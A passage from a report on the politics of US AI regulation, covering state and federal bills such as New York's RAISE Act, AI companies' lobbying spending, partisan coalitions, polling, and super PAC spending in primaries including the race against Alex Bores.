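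In April 2024, CAIP published the first edition of the Responsible AI Act, a complete model bill for Congress. It would have required private audits of the most advanced models and let a small government office block a model if its audit was inadequate. A year later, CAIP rewrote the bill to appeal to Republicans by relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. A nonprofit can't introduce a bill itself, though, and the influence Green-Lowe reports was on bills that members had already drafted.

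Legislators also take text from one another. In late 2024, 62 legislators from 32 states signed an open letter from the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, published by the privacy association IAPP. The signatories came from different parties and had worked together since 2022. They planned to release model bills for the 2025 sessions, but stressed that no member had to endorse another's text. The nonprofit Future Caucus hosts a newer bipartisan group, the National Task Force on State AI Policy. *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025) names its leaders as Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, and Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose own bill died after the White House opposed it.

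A much smaller group works on frontier AI rules through "Frontier AI Legislators", a private chat that Bores founded on the messaging app Signal. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* reports nine members from New York, Massachusetts, Illinois, Colorado, Vermont, California and Rhode Island, none of them Republicans. They share and adapt bill language and compare what lobbyists have told them. Priestley, also a member, says that only one or two people in a statehouse usually lead on AI, and that the chat made her less afraid of taking on the biggest companies.

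This is much the same help that Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to provide: expertise, drafting and warnings about opponents' next moves. The members get it from each other with almost no effort. But nine Democrats can't provide it to Republican colleagues, who will have to get it from someone else.

### The audit clause in New York's RAISE Act

Such a group can change a bill, as the history of one clause shows. Bores and his co-sponsor were working on the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would become New York's frontier law. Their draft had a section on third-party audits that they had come to regard as "weakened". They could have kept it, on the view that a weak audit duty was better than none.

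Bores took the problem to the Signal group. According to Axios, other members worried that the section would become the upper limit for audit laws in other states. A lobbyist there could have pointed to New York and asked why the legislature needed anything stricter. Bores and his co-sponsor removed the section and kept the idea for another bill.

Illinois enacted its audit requirement later, in July 2026. The chat included Illinois members, so the sequence fits the group's strategy, but it doesn't prove that their discussion affected the Illinois text. The account of New York's decision also comes from Bores himself, who was running for Congress when he gave it.

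Bores says he dropped audits from the RAISE Act because he wanted stronger ones. If so, anyone who went by the text of the bill would have misjudged his position. A weakened clause can be evidence of lobbying, but when a clause is removed entirely, its strongest supporters may have made that decision.

The sponsors lost control of the text when the bill reached the governor. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* says that Leading the Future's Democratic arm began advertising against Bores shortly before Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was considering a weaker version of the bill. The timing alone doesn't show that the advertisements influenced her.

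### From a shared task force to a party commission

Members of Congress have also organised their own education on AI. In February 2024 House leaders created a bipartisan task force with twelve members from each party. Its chair was Jay Obernolte, the Republican who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, and its co-chair was Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The task force published 89 recommendations that December. Members of such a task force get the same briefings and a common vocabulary, whatever their party, even when they disagree about what to do.

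Lieu now has a similar role within his own party, leading the House Democratic AI Commission with Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee. MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* says the commission is expected to help set the party's AI platform, which gives advocates a reason to lobby it before most Democrats have settled their views.

MacKenzie's organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, and two other groups gathered over 25,000 petitions against a freeze on state AI laws. More than 3,000 came from the three leaders' districts, or roughly a thousand per district of about 760,000 people. Hall and Deardorff would expect such a campaign to make allies work harder and opponents less active, and to change votes mainly among nearly undecided members.

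### What the companies spend

The leading AI developers started lobbying Washington recently and have increased their spending quickly. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). The figures for 2026 come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Quartz (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026):

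| Federal lobbying, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in dispute, spent $2.15 million on lobbying in the third quarter. The three companies' filings add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, puts the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, since Nvidia uses a tax-code definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's. The filings are therefore a good guide to the growth in each company's lobbying spending but a poor way to rank Nvidia against the other two.

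Older technology companies spend more on lobbying, though their lobbying covers many subjects besides AI. Meta spent $5.8 million and Amazon $4.4 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). According to Fortune (2026), 307 lobbyists worked for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. By comparison, CAIP never had more than ten full-time employees in total.

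Election spending is larger than lobbying spending. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $9.4 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, not much more than Leading the Future spent against Bores in one primary. But unlike advertising, lobbying pays for repeated contact with the offices that write the law, where lobbyists can suggest changes such as a better definition to committee lawyers.

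Lobbying filings list the subjects a company lobbied on, but they don't show whether it supported a given provision, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), Anthropic lobbied on export controls, children's online safety and the electricity costs of data centres, while OpenAI's subjects included cybersecurity tests for frontier models and safety oversight. Anthropic also funds a group that backs candidates who want more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, quoted by Infobae, goes too far when he says that all the money is on the side of no regulation.

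Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that AI companies have lobbied as much to win a supportive industrial policy as to deter regulation.

### Donors behind the policy groups

Safety groups depend heavily on philanthropy, and critics say the donors are buying influence too. The best-known case involves congressional fellows, who work in a member's office while an outside organisation pays them. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying for AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and critics said the funding steered Congress towards focusing on speculative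 catastrophes and adopting rules that would suit leading developers.

Horizon replies that it is nonpartisan and does not direct its fellows' policy work. Even if that is true, the donor has some influence because it chooses the subject. An office with a free AI specialist will probably do more on AI than it would without one, whatever the specialist believes. The stronger claim that fellows change what members want would need evidence that a member's position changed after the fellow arrived.

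CAIP's experience complicates the idea that donors buy legislation. CAIP lobbied openly for mandatory rules, and Green-Lowe says traditional donors declined to keep funding it, which left it about to close. He thinks they spend too much on research and too little on advocacy. He was asking for money at the time, and donors may have had good reasons to doubt CAIP in particular. Still, their decision determined whether CAIP's staff could keep meeting with congressional offices.

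The industry also has its own nonprofits. Build American AI, which is affiliated with Leading the Future, asks candidates for their views on AI policy. Brendan Fischer of the Campaign Legal Center told Transformer that a few "megadonors" were pressing politicians in both parties to adopt the industry's agenda.

Hall and Deardorff's model suggests a different worry, which applies to both companies and philanthropists. A legislator who accepts help from a group she already agrees with can honestly say that nobody pressured her, but her staff may spend less time on her constituents' other concerns because nobody has paid for a specialist to work on those.

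## The groups inside each party and the growing partisan split

A legislator's position on AI increasingly depends on her party, regardless of who briefs her. The groups within each party still disagree. Republicans are divided over whether government should restrain AI companies at all, while Democrats mostly argue about how much to restrain them.

### The Republican coalition

Technology investors want one light federal law that would override state rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who fund Leading the Future, gave $116 million over the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Technology donors gave Republican campaign committees and groups more than $600 million, Miller and Morris report in *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون*, in the Emirati newspaper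 Al Bayan. That total covers the whole technology sector, so it probably overstates what donors gave because of AI.

Free-market Republicans oppose most regulation on principle. Representative Tom McClintock of California told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, "The less government is involved in this, the better." Senator Mike Lee of Utah argued in an article for easier permits so that companies could build more AI infrastructure.

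China hawks often reach the same conclusion because they fear rules would slow American companies. Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky calls AI a matter of economic competitiveness, national security and China. But concern about China also leads Republicans such as Speaker Mike Johnson to support limits on chip exports, which reduce chipmakers' sales.

Populists want much stricter rules. In May 2026 the group Humans First sent President Trump a letter signed by more than 60 people, including his former strategist Steve Bannon. The signatories asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. Government approval before release goes further than California's frontier law. The prevailing view in the White House was that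 light regulation would win the AI race, and even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

About three dozen of the letter's signatories were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for AI regulation for years. Safety advocates had therefore found allies in a part of the Republican coalition that cares more about families and jobs than about compute thresholds.

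Family groups mainly want protection for children, and they defend the state laws that provide it. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), written for the Institute for Family Studies, examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33, from 12 states, regulated the companies that develop or deploy AI. Hayden was answering David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who had cited 1,200 state bills as evidence that fifty states were going in fifty directions. The count shows that Sacks's number greatly exaggerates the burden, since most bills never become law. But the enacted laws may still conflict, and a single strict law in a large state can affect every major developer.

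Sources disagree about the position of another conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) calls it "pro-AI" and says it is allied with the technology investors. Miller and Morris say it favours regulation, and its leader, Janet Kelly, said after the midterms that voters expected very fast action on AI. *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (Nicastro, 2026) also places an adviser to the group among the sceptics. Gage's label is probably wrong. The group spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, but that shows which party it supports, not what it wants on AI.

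Defenders of state power object to the federal government overriding state laws, whatever the laws contain. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation. Two months later, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida was still promoting a bill that would require minors to get a parent's permission to use companion chatbots, according to WBHM's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026). In Congress, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee offered a compromise bill that would set a federal standard but let states enact stronger protections for children and consumers, Hayden notes.

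The populist, religious and state-power groups have the support of many voters and well-known politicians, while the investors have the most money and, for most of 2026, had the president's support. Trump later ordered some additional oversight of AI companies, but he has generally opposed strict regulation. If groups control the Republican Party, the investors have so far been the strongest of them. But Trump may have chosen the position himself and most Republicans followed, which would fit the politician-centred theory better.

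### The Democratic coalition

Labour worries most about jobs, but its clearest electoral effort opposes the AI industry's political spending. The American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors support Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that also draws support from employees of AI companies. Gage reports that the super PAC's stated goal is to make AI money "politically toxic". It opposed five candidates in the general election, including one Democrat, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California.

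Progressives want to limit the power of AI companies and their owners. A few days before the midterms, House progressives introduced a resolution against any government bailout if the AI boom collapses, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants to go much further. Miller and Morris quote her as saying that Democrats should put halting advanced AI development and banning superintelligence at the top of their agenda.

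Civil-rights and consumer groups have worked on AI policy for longer than most others. They want to stop automated systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, insurance or public benefits. In 2021, twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice organisations testified for a Colorado bill on insurers' use of algorithms, as Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) recount in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Frontier AI rules address a different danger, so these groups and safety advocates can support the same candidate for unrelated reasons.

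Environmental demands focus on data centres. One proposal in Colorado would require them to run on renewable energy. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, sponsored the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, though he is more concerned with who controls AI and for what purpose.

Business-friendly Democrats want lighter rules. Colorado enacted the country's broadest law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and Governor Jared Polis later called a special session to rework it, saying the state should not hamper new technologies. He also said he would prefer a federal framework. The legislature could agree only to delay enforcement until June 2026.

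Technology donors give to Democrats on both sides of the dispute. A super PAC in the Anthropic-backed Public First network spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee of the House Democratic AI Commission defeat a progressive challenger. Leading the Future spent over $300,000 on another House Democrat, Jared Moskowitz of Florida, in the primaries. Technology companies also sought Democratic contacts as the party's prospects improved. Palantir and Meta hired lobbying firms with closer ties to Democrats, and OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, a daughter of the party's Senate leader, according to Miller and Morris.

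*'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* (Winsor, 2026) found in September 2026 that Democratic leaders were reluctant to run against the AI industry on anything except data centres, even though their coalition includes unions, progressives and environmentalists. The group-centred theory can explain that reluctance if business-friendly members and donors had enough influence to block a common position, but it can't easily explain why the more numerous groups accepted the leaders' reluctance.

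### How a new issue becomes partisan

Many early state AI laws passed with votes from both parties. Jacobson and colleagues wanted to know why some won support from both parties and others didn't. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2 percent. They also studied the hearings, debates and votes behind four cases of AI regulation, one in Idaho, one in Illinois and two in Colorado.

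Of the legislators who answered, 65 percent wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. But the parties disagreed about what government should do. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats preferred formal regulation to softer forms of oversight, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Support for building up the government's own expertise in AI was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans.

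Jacobson and colleagues identify four "partisan triggers" that can turn general agreement into a party fight:

- **The definition of the problem.** Members of both parties disliked secret "black box" systems. They divided when supporters of a bill described the problem as racial bias, on which the parties already had opposing positions.
- **The policy tool.** Requirements to notify people or get their consent attracted both parties, while reporting duties and larger agencies lost Republican votes.
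- **The stakeholders.** Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as people to listen to. On narrower questions, both parties gave academics similar weight.
- **The policy subsystem.** A subsystem is the set of groups, officials and familiar arguments around an established subject, such as criminal justice or education. A bill attached to one tends to inherit its party divisions.

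In Illinois, regulation of AI video interviews lost some Republican support when the policy tool and the problem it addressed changed. In 2019, with support from both parties, the state required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. A small bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted against the amendment, even though it contained no enforcement provisions.

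Because AI touches so many subjects, a bill's supporters can often choose which subsystem to attach it to, a practice Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping. Supporters can stay in the same legislature and change what the bill appears to be about. In the better-known practice of venue shopping, a group instead chooses the institution most likely to help it, such as a court or a friendlier committee.

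In 2019, Idaho passed a law on pretrial risk assessment tools, which courts use to help decide which defendants to release before trial. The bill, introduced by Republican Greg Chaney, originally required proof that the tools were free of bias. Opponents denied that the tools were racially biased, and a defence lawyers' association argued that cash bail was the greater injustice. Chaney then stressed that nobody could see how much weight an algorithm gave to each factor. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described an earlier lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, which made the bill look like a response to government use of AI in general. The bill barely got out of committee. Chaney dropped the requirement to prove fairness but kept public access to the tools' documents and data, and the bill passed the Republican-dominated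 legislature unanimously.

Business interests also helped. Pretrial tools threaten bail bond insurers' business because courts may use the tools to release people without bail. The head of the insurers' trade association played a central part in drafting the bill, so Republicans who usually listen to industry heard from one that wanted regulation.

Colorado's two cases are harder to interpret. The 2021 insurance bill set civil-rights groups against insurers and passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a bill that paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools won some Republican votes, even though a pause is stricter than the self-testing in the insurance law. Six academics supported it, and only two industry witnesses testified against it. Jacobson and colleagues credit the academics, divisions among the technology's users, and the decision to cover schools as well as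 police. Any of these could explain the difference, but so could the fact that the second law restricted public agencies instead of private companies.

The study has other limits. Legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, and no legislators from California or Texas took part. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but 54 percent of all state legislators. The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they miss any that failed because of party conflict. The triggers are a plausible explanation of how partisanship starts, but the study can't show how much each one contributes.

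New York's RAISE Act addresses catastrophic harm from frontier models, an issue neither party owned. Hayden notes that the Trump administration nevertheless grouped it with Colorado's discrimination law as "woke" legislation from Democratic states. In this case of subsystem shopping, the bill's opponents attached a safety law to an argument on which Republicans already agreed. By contrast, DeSantis and New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, make similar arguments for chatbot rules for children because protecting children fits both parties' existing commitments.

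The framework gives little attention to presidents, perhaps because its cases come from state legislatures before 2023. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that bipartisan work in Congress suffered when Trump chose a hands-off approach. Vince Fong, a California Republican, called Trump's leadership on AI "critical". A cue from a party's leader may divide legislators even when the bill, the problem and the witnesses stay the same.

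### Where members of Congress stand

Anusha Mathur of NOTUS tried to measure the division in Congress in mid-2026. She collected members' public statements and bills on AI and classified each member as generally positive, generally critical or mixed. Members who sponsored stronger safeguards usually counted as critical, and those who called for deregulation to speed up AI usually counted as positive. She found enough material to classify 256 members, though her party figures (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255.

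Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15 percent were critical. Among the Democrats, nearly 60 percent were critical and fewer than 15 percent were positive.

Mathur describes her method as subjective, and members' responses changed some of her classifications. She emailed every member to ask whether their classification was right. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Staff for many Democrats objected that "critical" was too simple, and she moved about a dozen of those Democrats to "mixed". Dave Min of California, for example, had warned at a roundtable that AI's effects could lead to a revolution. After her email, he sent a statement that praised AI's "exciting" innovation and mentioned its risks.

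Without those changes, roughly 68 percent of Democrats would have been classified as critical, close to the share of Republicans classified as positive. Only one Democrat objected to being called positive, and the only Republican request was from an aide who wanted a member moved from mixed to positive. Democrats were evidently less comfortable with their side of the argument than Republicans were with theirs.

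Some Democrats probably do hold mixed views, and others worry about losing to China. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution offers another explanation, the large sums AI donors were spending on the election. If members softened their statements because they feared that money, this would be discipline, but Mathur's email exchange doesn't show whether the change came from fear or was a sincere correction.

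The database also leaves out more than half of Congress. Members with little to say about AI may be less partisan than those who speak about it, so the split in Congress as a whole could be smaller. A positive view of AI doesn't rule out support for regulation. None of the Republicans Mathur interviewed opposed all rules, and the year before, the Senate had voted 99–1 against a freeze on state AI laws.

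### Voters who want more rules in both parties

Voters have divided much less than their representatives. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results of two national surveys of about 1,300 adults:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
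| Oppose new data centres in their area, February–March 2026 | 57% | 39% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area, June–July 2026 | 69% | 54% |

The five-point rise in Republican support for more regulation could be sampling error, but the fifteen-point rise in Republican opposition to local data centres in four months is too large to be. At least on data centres, Republican voters were moving away from the position of most Republicans in Congress.

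Other polls show similar agreement, although the wording of the questions matters. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports that 72 percent of each party's voters supported mandatory safety tests before release, but the question mentioned no cost, which made it easy to agree. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) asked voters to weigh stricter rules against keeping the lead over China, and a majority chose stricter rules. Republicans were less enthusiastic, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it.

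Voters do split by party when a question raises an older party dispute, much as Jacobson and colleagues' triggers would suggest. In a Fox News (2026) poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Voters look less partisan than state legislators did on the size of government. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) found that large majorities of both parties in competitive states and districts favoured a new federal agency for AI.

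Part of the gap between politicians and voters arises because NOTUS classified members by their attitude to AI, while the polls measure views on regulation. A person can like AI and still want more rules. In the spring survey, 43 percent of people who expected AI's effects on the country to be very positive said the government had done too little, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). Many of the Republicans whom NOTUS calls positive might agree with those respondents on a particular bill.

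A gap remains. Several Republicans told NOTUS that they wanted less regulation than Democrats did, while most Republican voters wanted more than there was. The electoral blind spot is one explanation. A Republican voter who wants stricter AI rules may still vote for a representative who opposes them, because she agrees with him on taxes and immigration or doesn't know his position on AI. HR NEWS noted before the midterms that voters were wary of AI but did not yet rank it among the issues that decided their votes. In the November exit polls, however, many voters called it important, so the blind spot may now protect these representatives less.

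Donors, lobbyists and party leaders watch a representative's record on AI more closely than anyone else. A Republican who supports an audit bill could anger the White House immediately and gain little from voters who never hear about the vote. So he has reason to follow his party's position even when he knows most of his voters disagree.

Voters may also have lacked a clear signal about where each party stands on AI. Annenberg's researchers asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. AI regulation had the smallest partisan difference, yet 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought Harris would do better. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, says the public is waiting to see what politicians will do. Democrats and Republicans already give very different answers when a question names their leaders, so voters could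 divide quickly once those leaders campaign on AI.

There are some early signs of a partisan split over AI. In May, The Washington Times (2026) reported a survey in which 44 percent of Republicans said they had become more positive about AI in the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats. Trust in government has changed too. In a 2025 Pew survey cited by Tech Brew (2025), 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats were more supportive of regulation but less confident in the government that would carry it out, probably because Trump was running it.

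## How AI donors choose candidates in primaries

Both parties have members who want light AI rules and members who want strict ones, so donors on either side of that debate have reason to spend in both parties' primaries. Leading the Future set up a separate arm for each party, following the model of the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake. Fairshake spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Public First, which launched a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it, also has an arm for each party.

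### Leading the Future

The Leading the Future network launched in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm behind it, and OpenAI had both supported a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected that summer. The network's lead super PAC, also called Leading the Future, collects most of the money. It funds Think Big, which spends on Democratic races; American Mission, which spends on Republican ones; and Build American AI, the network's nonprofit.

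The network said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but NOTUS found only $50.3 million in the lead super PAC's year-end filing. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, his wife Anna, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave nearly all of that, at $12.5 million each. Think Big and American Mission reported another $750,000 from the investor Ron Conway and from Lonsdale Enterprises. The remaining $74 million or so was presumably either in the nonprofit or only pledged. By July 2026 the three super PACs had raised $75.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*, a tracker based partly on federal filings.

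Brockman dropped a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected to the network's campaign against Alex Bores, NDTV Profit reports, and Conway said in October that he would not donate again. The network's lead super PAC still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after passing $10 million to each party arm, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

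OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms and that Brockman gives as a private individual, but the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that the company's global policy chief helped conceive the network. The AI search company Perplexity cannot legally give to a super PAC because it is a federal contractor, but Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that $100,000 reached Leading the Future through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI.

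Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, told CNBC that the group doesn't oppose state laws as such, but the national framework it wants would override at least some of them.

### Public First and Anthropic's condition

Public First Action, a social welfare nonprofit, heads the Public First network and funds its three super PACs: Public First, which works with both parties; Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Democrats; and Defending Our Values, for Republicans. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, lead the two partisan super PACs.

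In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action. Its statement mentioned no restriction, and many news outlets assumed the money would pay for campaign advertising. In April the company said it had barred the nonprofit from using the gift to influence federal elections. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, the company disclosed this only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions from federal contractors. In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and said neither gift could be used to influence any federal, state or local candidate's election.

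The condition on Anthropic's $40 million donation prevents Public First Action from spending it on campaign advertisements, but the donation can still allow the group to spend more of other donors' money on them. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, a nonprofit like Public First Action can spend just under half of its money on elections. If it spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it could spend almost as much of other donors' money on elections.

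Education and campaigning are also hard to tell apart. Public First Action ran an ad saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Representative Josh Gottheimer and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. The ad may not count as political activity, because it didn't tell anyone how to vote.

Transformer concluded in April that Public First might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". By late June, Public First's Democratic arm had spent more than $13 million on one primary. People at Anthropic gave the network's super PACs about $3.2 million, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. At least $7.5 million more came through Public First Action from donors it hasn't named. Public First Action lists transparency among its top issues for AI companies, but Leading the Future's super PACs disclose more about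 their funding than Public First's do.

Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had announced $20 million by June, about a quarter of the $80 million. Scripps News reported that half came from Anthropic, probably because it compared the June total with the company's total after its July gift.

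The network wants frontier developers to disclose more about risk, and it opposes preempting state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Carson told CNBC that a comprehensive federal law could reasonably override state laws. The two networks therefore disagree mostly about how strict a federal law should be before it replaces state laws. Critics say Anthropic supports rules that would help its business. Anthropic replies that these rules would bring it more scrutiny, and that transparency duties should apply only to companies with the most powerful models.

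Anthropic also has a conventional committee, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates. Employees fund it and may each contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

### Meta and Guardrails Alliance

Meta has concentrated on state elections. It committed $65 million to four super PACs that back AI-friendly politicians, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. Two of them are new: Forge the Future Project supports Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats. They began in Texas, where Meta is building three data centres, and in at least four races for the Illinois legislature. ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* lists $2.8 million in contributions to the Republican committee, a small part of the $65 million,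 and $1.4 million in spending.

Guardrails Alliance, the labour-backed super PAC, had much less money. It spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and the Montana Republican Aaron Flint, and $300,000 to support Gomez's opponent, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Because it mainly aims to counter the industry's money, it can choose races by looking at which candidates Leading the Future is supporting.

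### From screening to the first advertisement

Both large networks say they look for candidates with a record on AI. Fox News reported that Leading the Future called Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, one of its "proven legislative champions". Public First said it chose Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah because she had "worked the issue" and shown leadership among Republicans.

Maloy's opponent, Phil Lyman, suspected that she was chosen simply because Chris Stewart, who leads Public First's Republican arm, held her seat before she did. Lyman and Maloy also took similar positions on a disputed data centre in the state. But data centres are only one part of AI policy, and Maloy has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks, so her record alone could have justified the choice.

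After screening candidates, the networks looked for races where their money would matter, and often chose safe seats with no incumbent running because the primary winner almost always goes on to Congress. In April, Leading the Future promised $1.5 million for Republican candidates in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. All three districts were reliably Republican, according to Fox News, and Trump had already endorsed two of the candidates. A month later it promised $2 million for three Senate candidates in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, all endorsed by Trump.

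The networks then try to reach voters before they form an opinion. Leading the Future (2025) announced its first advertisements, in Texas's 10th district and New York's 12th, on 10 December 2025, more than six months before New York's primary on 23 June.

### Why so few advertisements mention AI

In most races, the ads give little sign that AI donors paid for them. One praised Maloy by quoting Trump, and another said Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon stood up to drug companies. In Illinois, Think Big's ads for two former members of Congress highlighted their votes for the Affordable Care Act, according to NBC News. The committees' names are also vague (Texas Tribune, 2026), so a voter who sees "Jobs and Democracy PAC" on the screen is unlikely to think of AI.

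AI matters less to voters than many other issues. A Blue Rose Research poll of more than 6,000 people ranked it 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). A candidate usually gains more from an advertisement about Trump or health care.

Most voters want more AI regulation than Leading the Future does, which gives it another reason to avoid the subject. Public First's position is more popular, but its advertisement for Maloy didn't mention AI either. Neither network has to change voters' minds about AI, as long as its candidate wins and knows who helped. The group-centred theory expects policy demanders to use the electoral blind spot in this way.

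### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken its reporting duties and penalties, and Leading the Future supports the resulting law. CNBC says the network opposed Bores largely because he had wanted a stricter law. In his campaign for Congress, he also called for independent safety tests of frontier models and a possible kill switch, and later for taxes on AI to pay people who lost work.

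Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring, and his district is so Democratic that the primary winner was likely to replace him. Micah Lasher, also a member of the Assembly, had worked for both Nadler and Hochul and had their endorsements. Bores was the underdog from the start, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*.

WYSU (2026) reports that an early advertisement against Bores argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Others attacked his former job at the data company Palantir, donations from its employees, and help he received in 2022 from a super PAC of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. One asked whether Bores should be the person shaping AI safety for children. Public First's side promoted the RAISE Act as the reason to elect him.

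By mid-February, opponents had spent $1.1 million against him. Jobs and Democracy PAC then put in its first $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Much of the money for Bores came near the end:

| Committee | Spending | Main source of money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Think Big, against Bores | $8.0–8.3 million | Leading the Future |
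| Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores | $13.2–15 million | Public First network |
| You Can Push Back, for Bores | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive |
| DREAM NYC, for Bores | $2.5 million | AI workers and other safety supporters |

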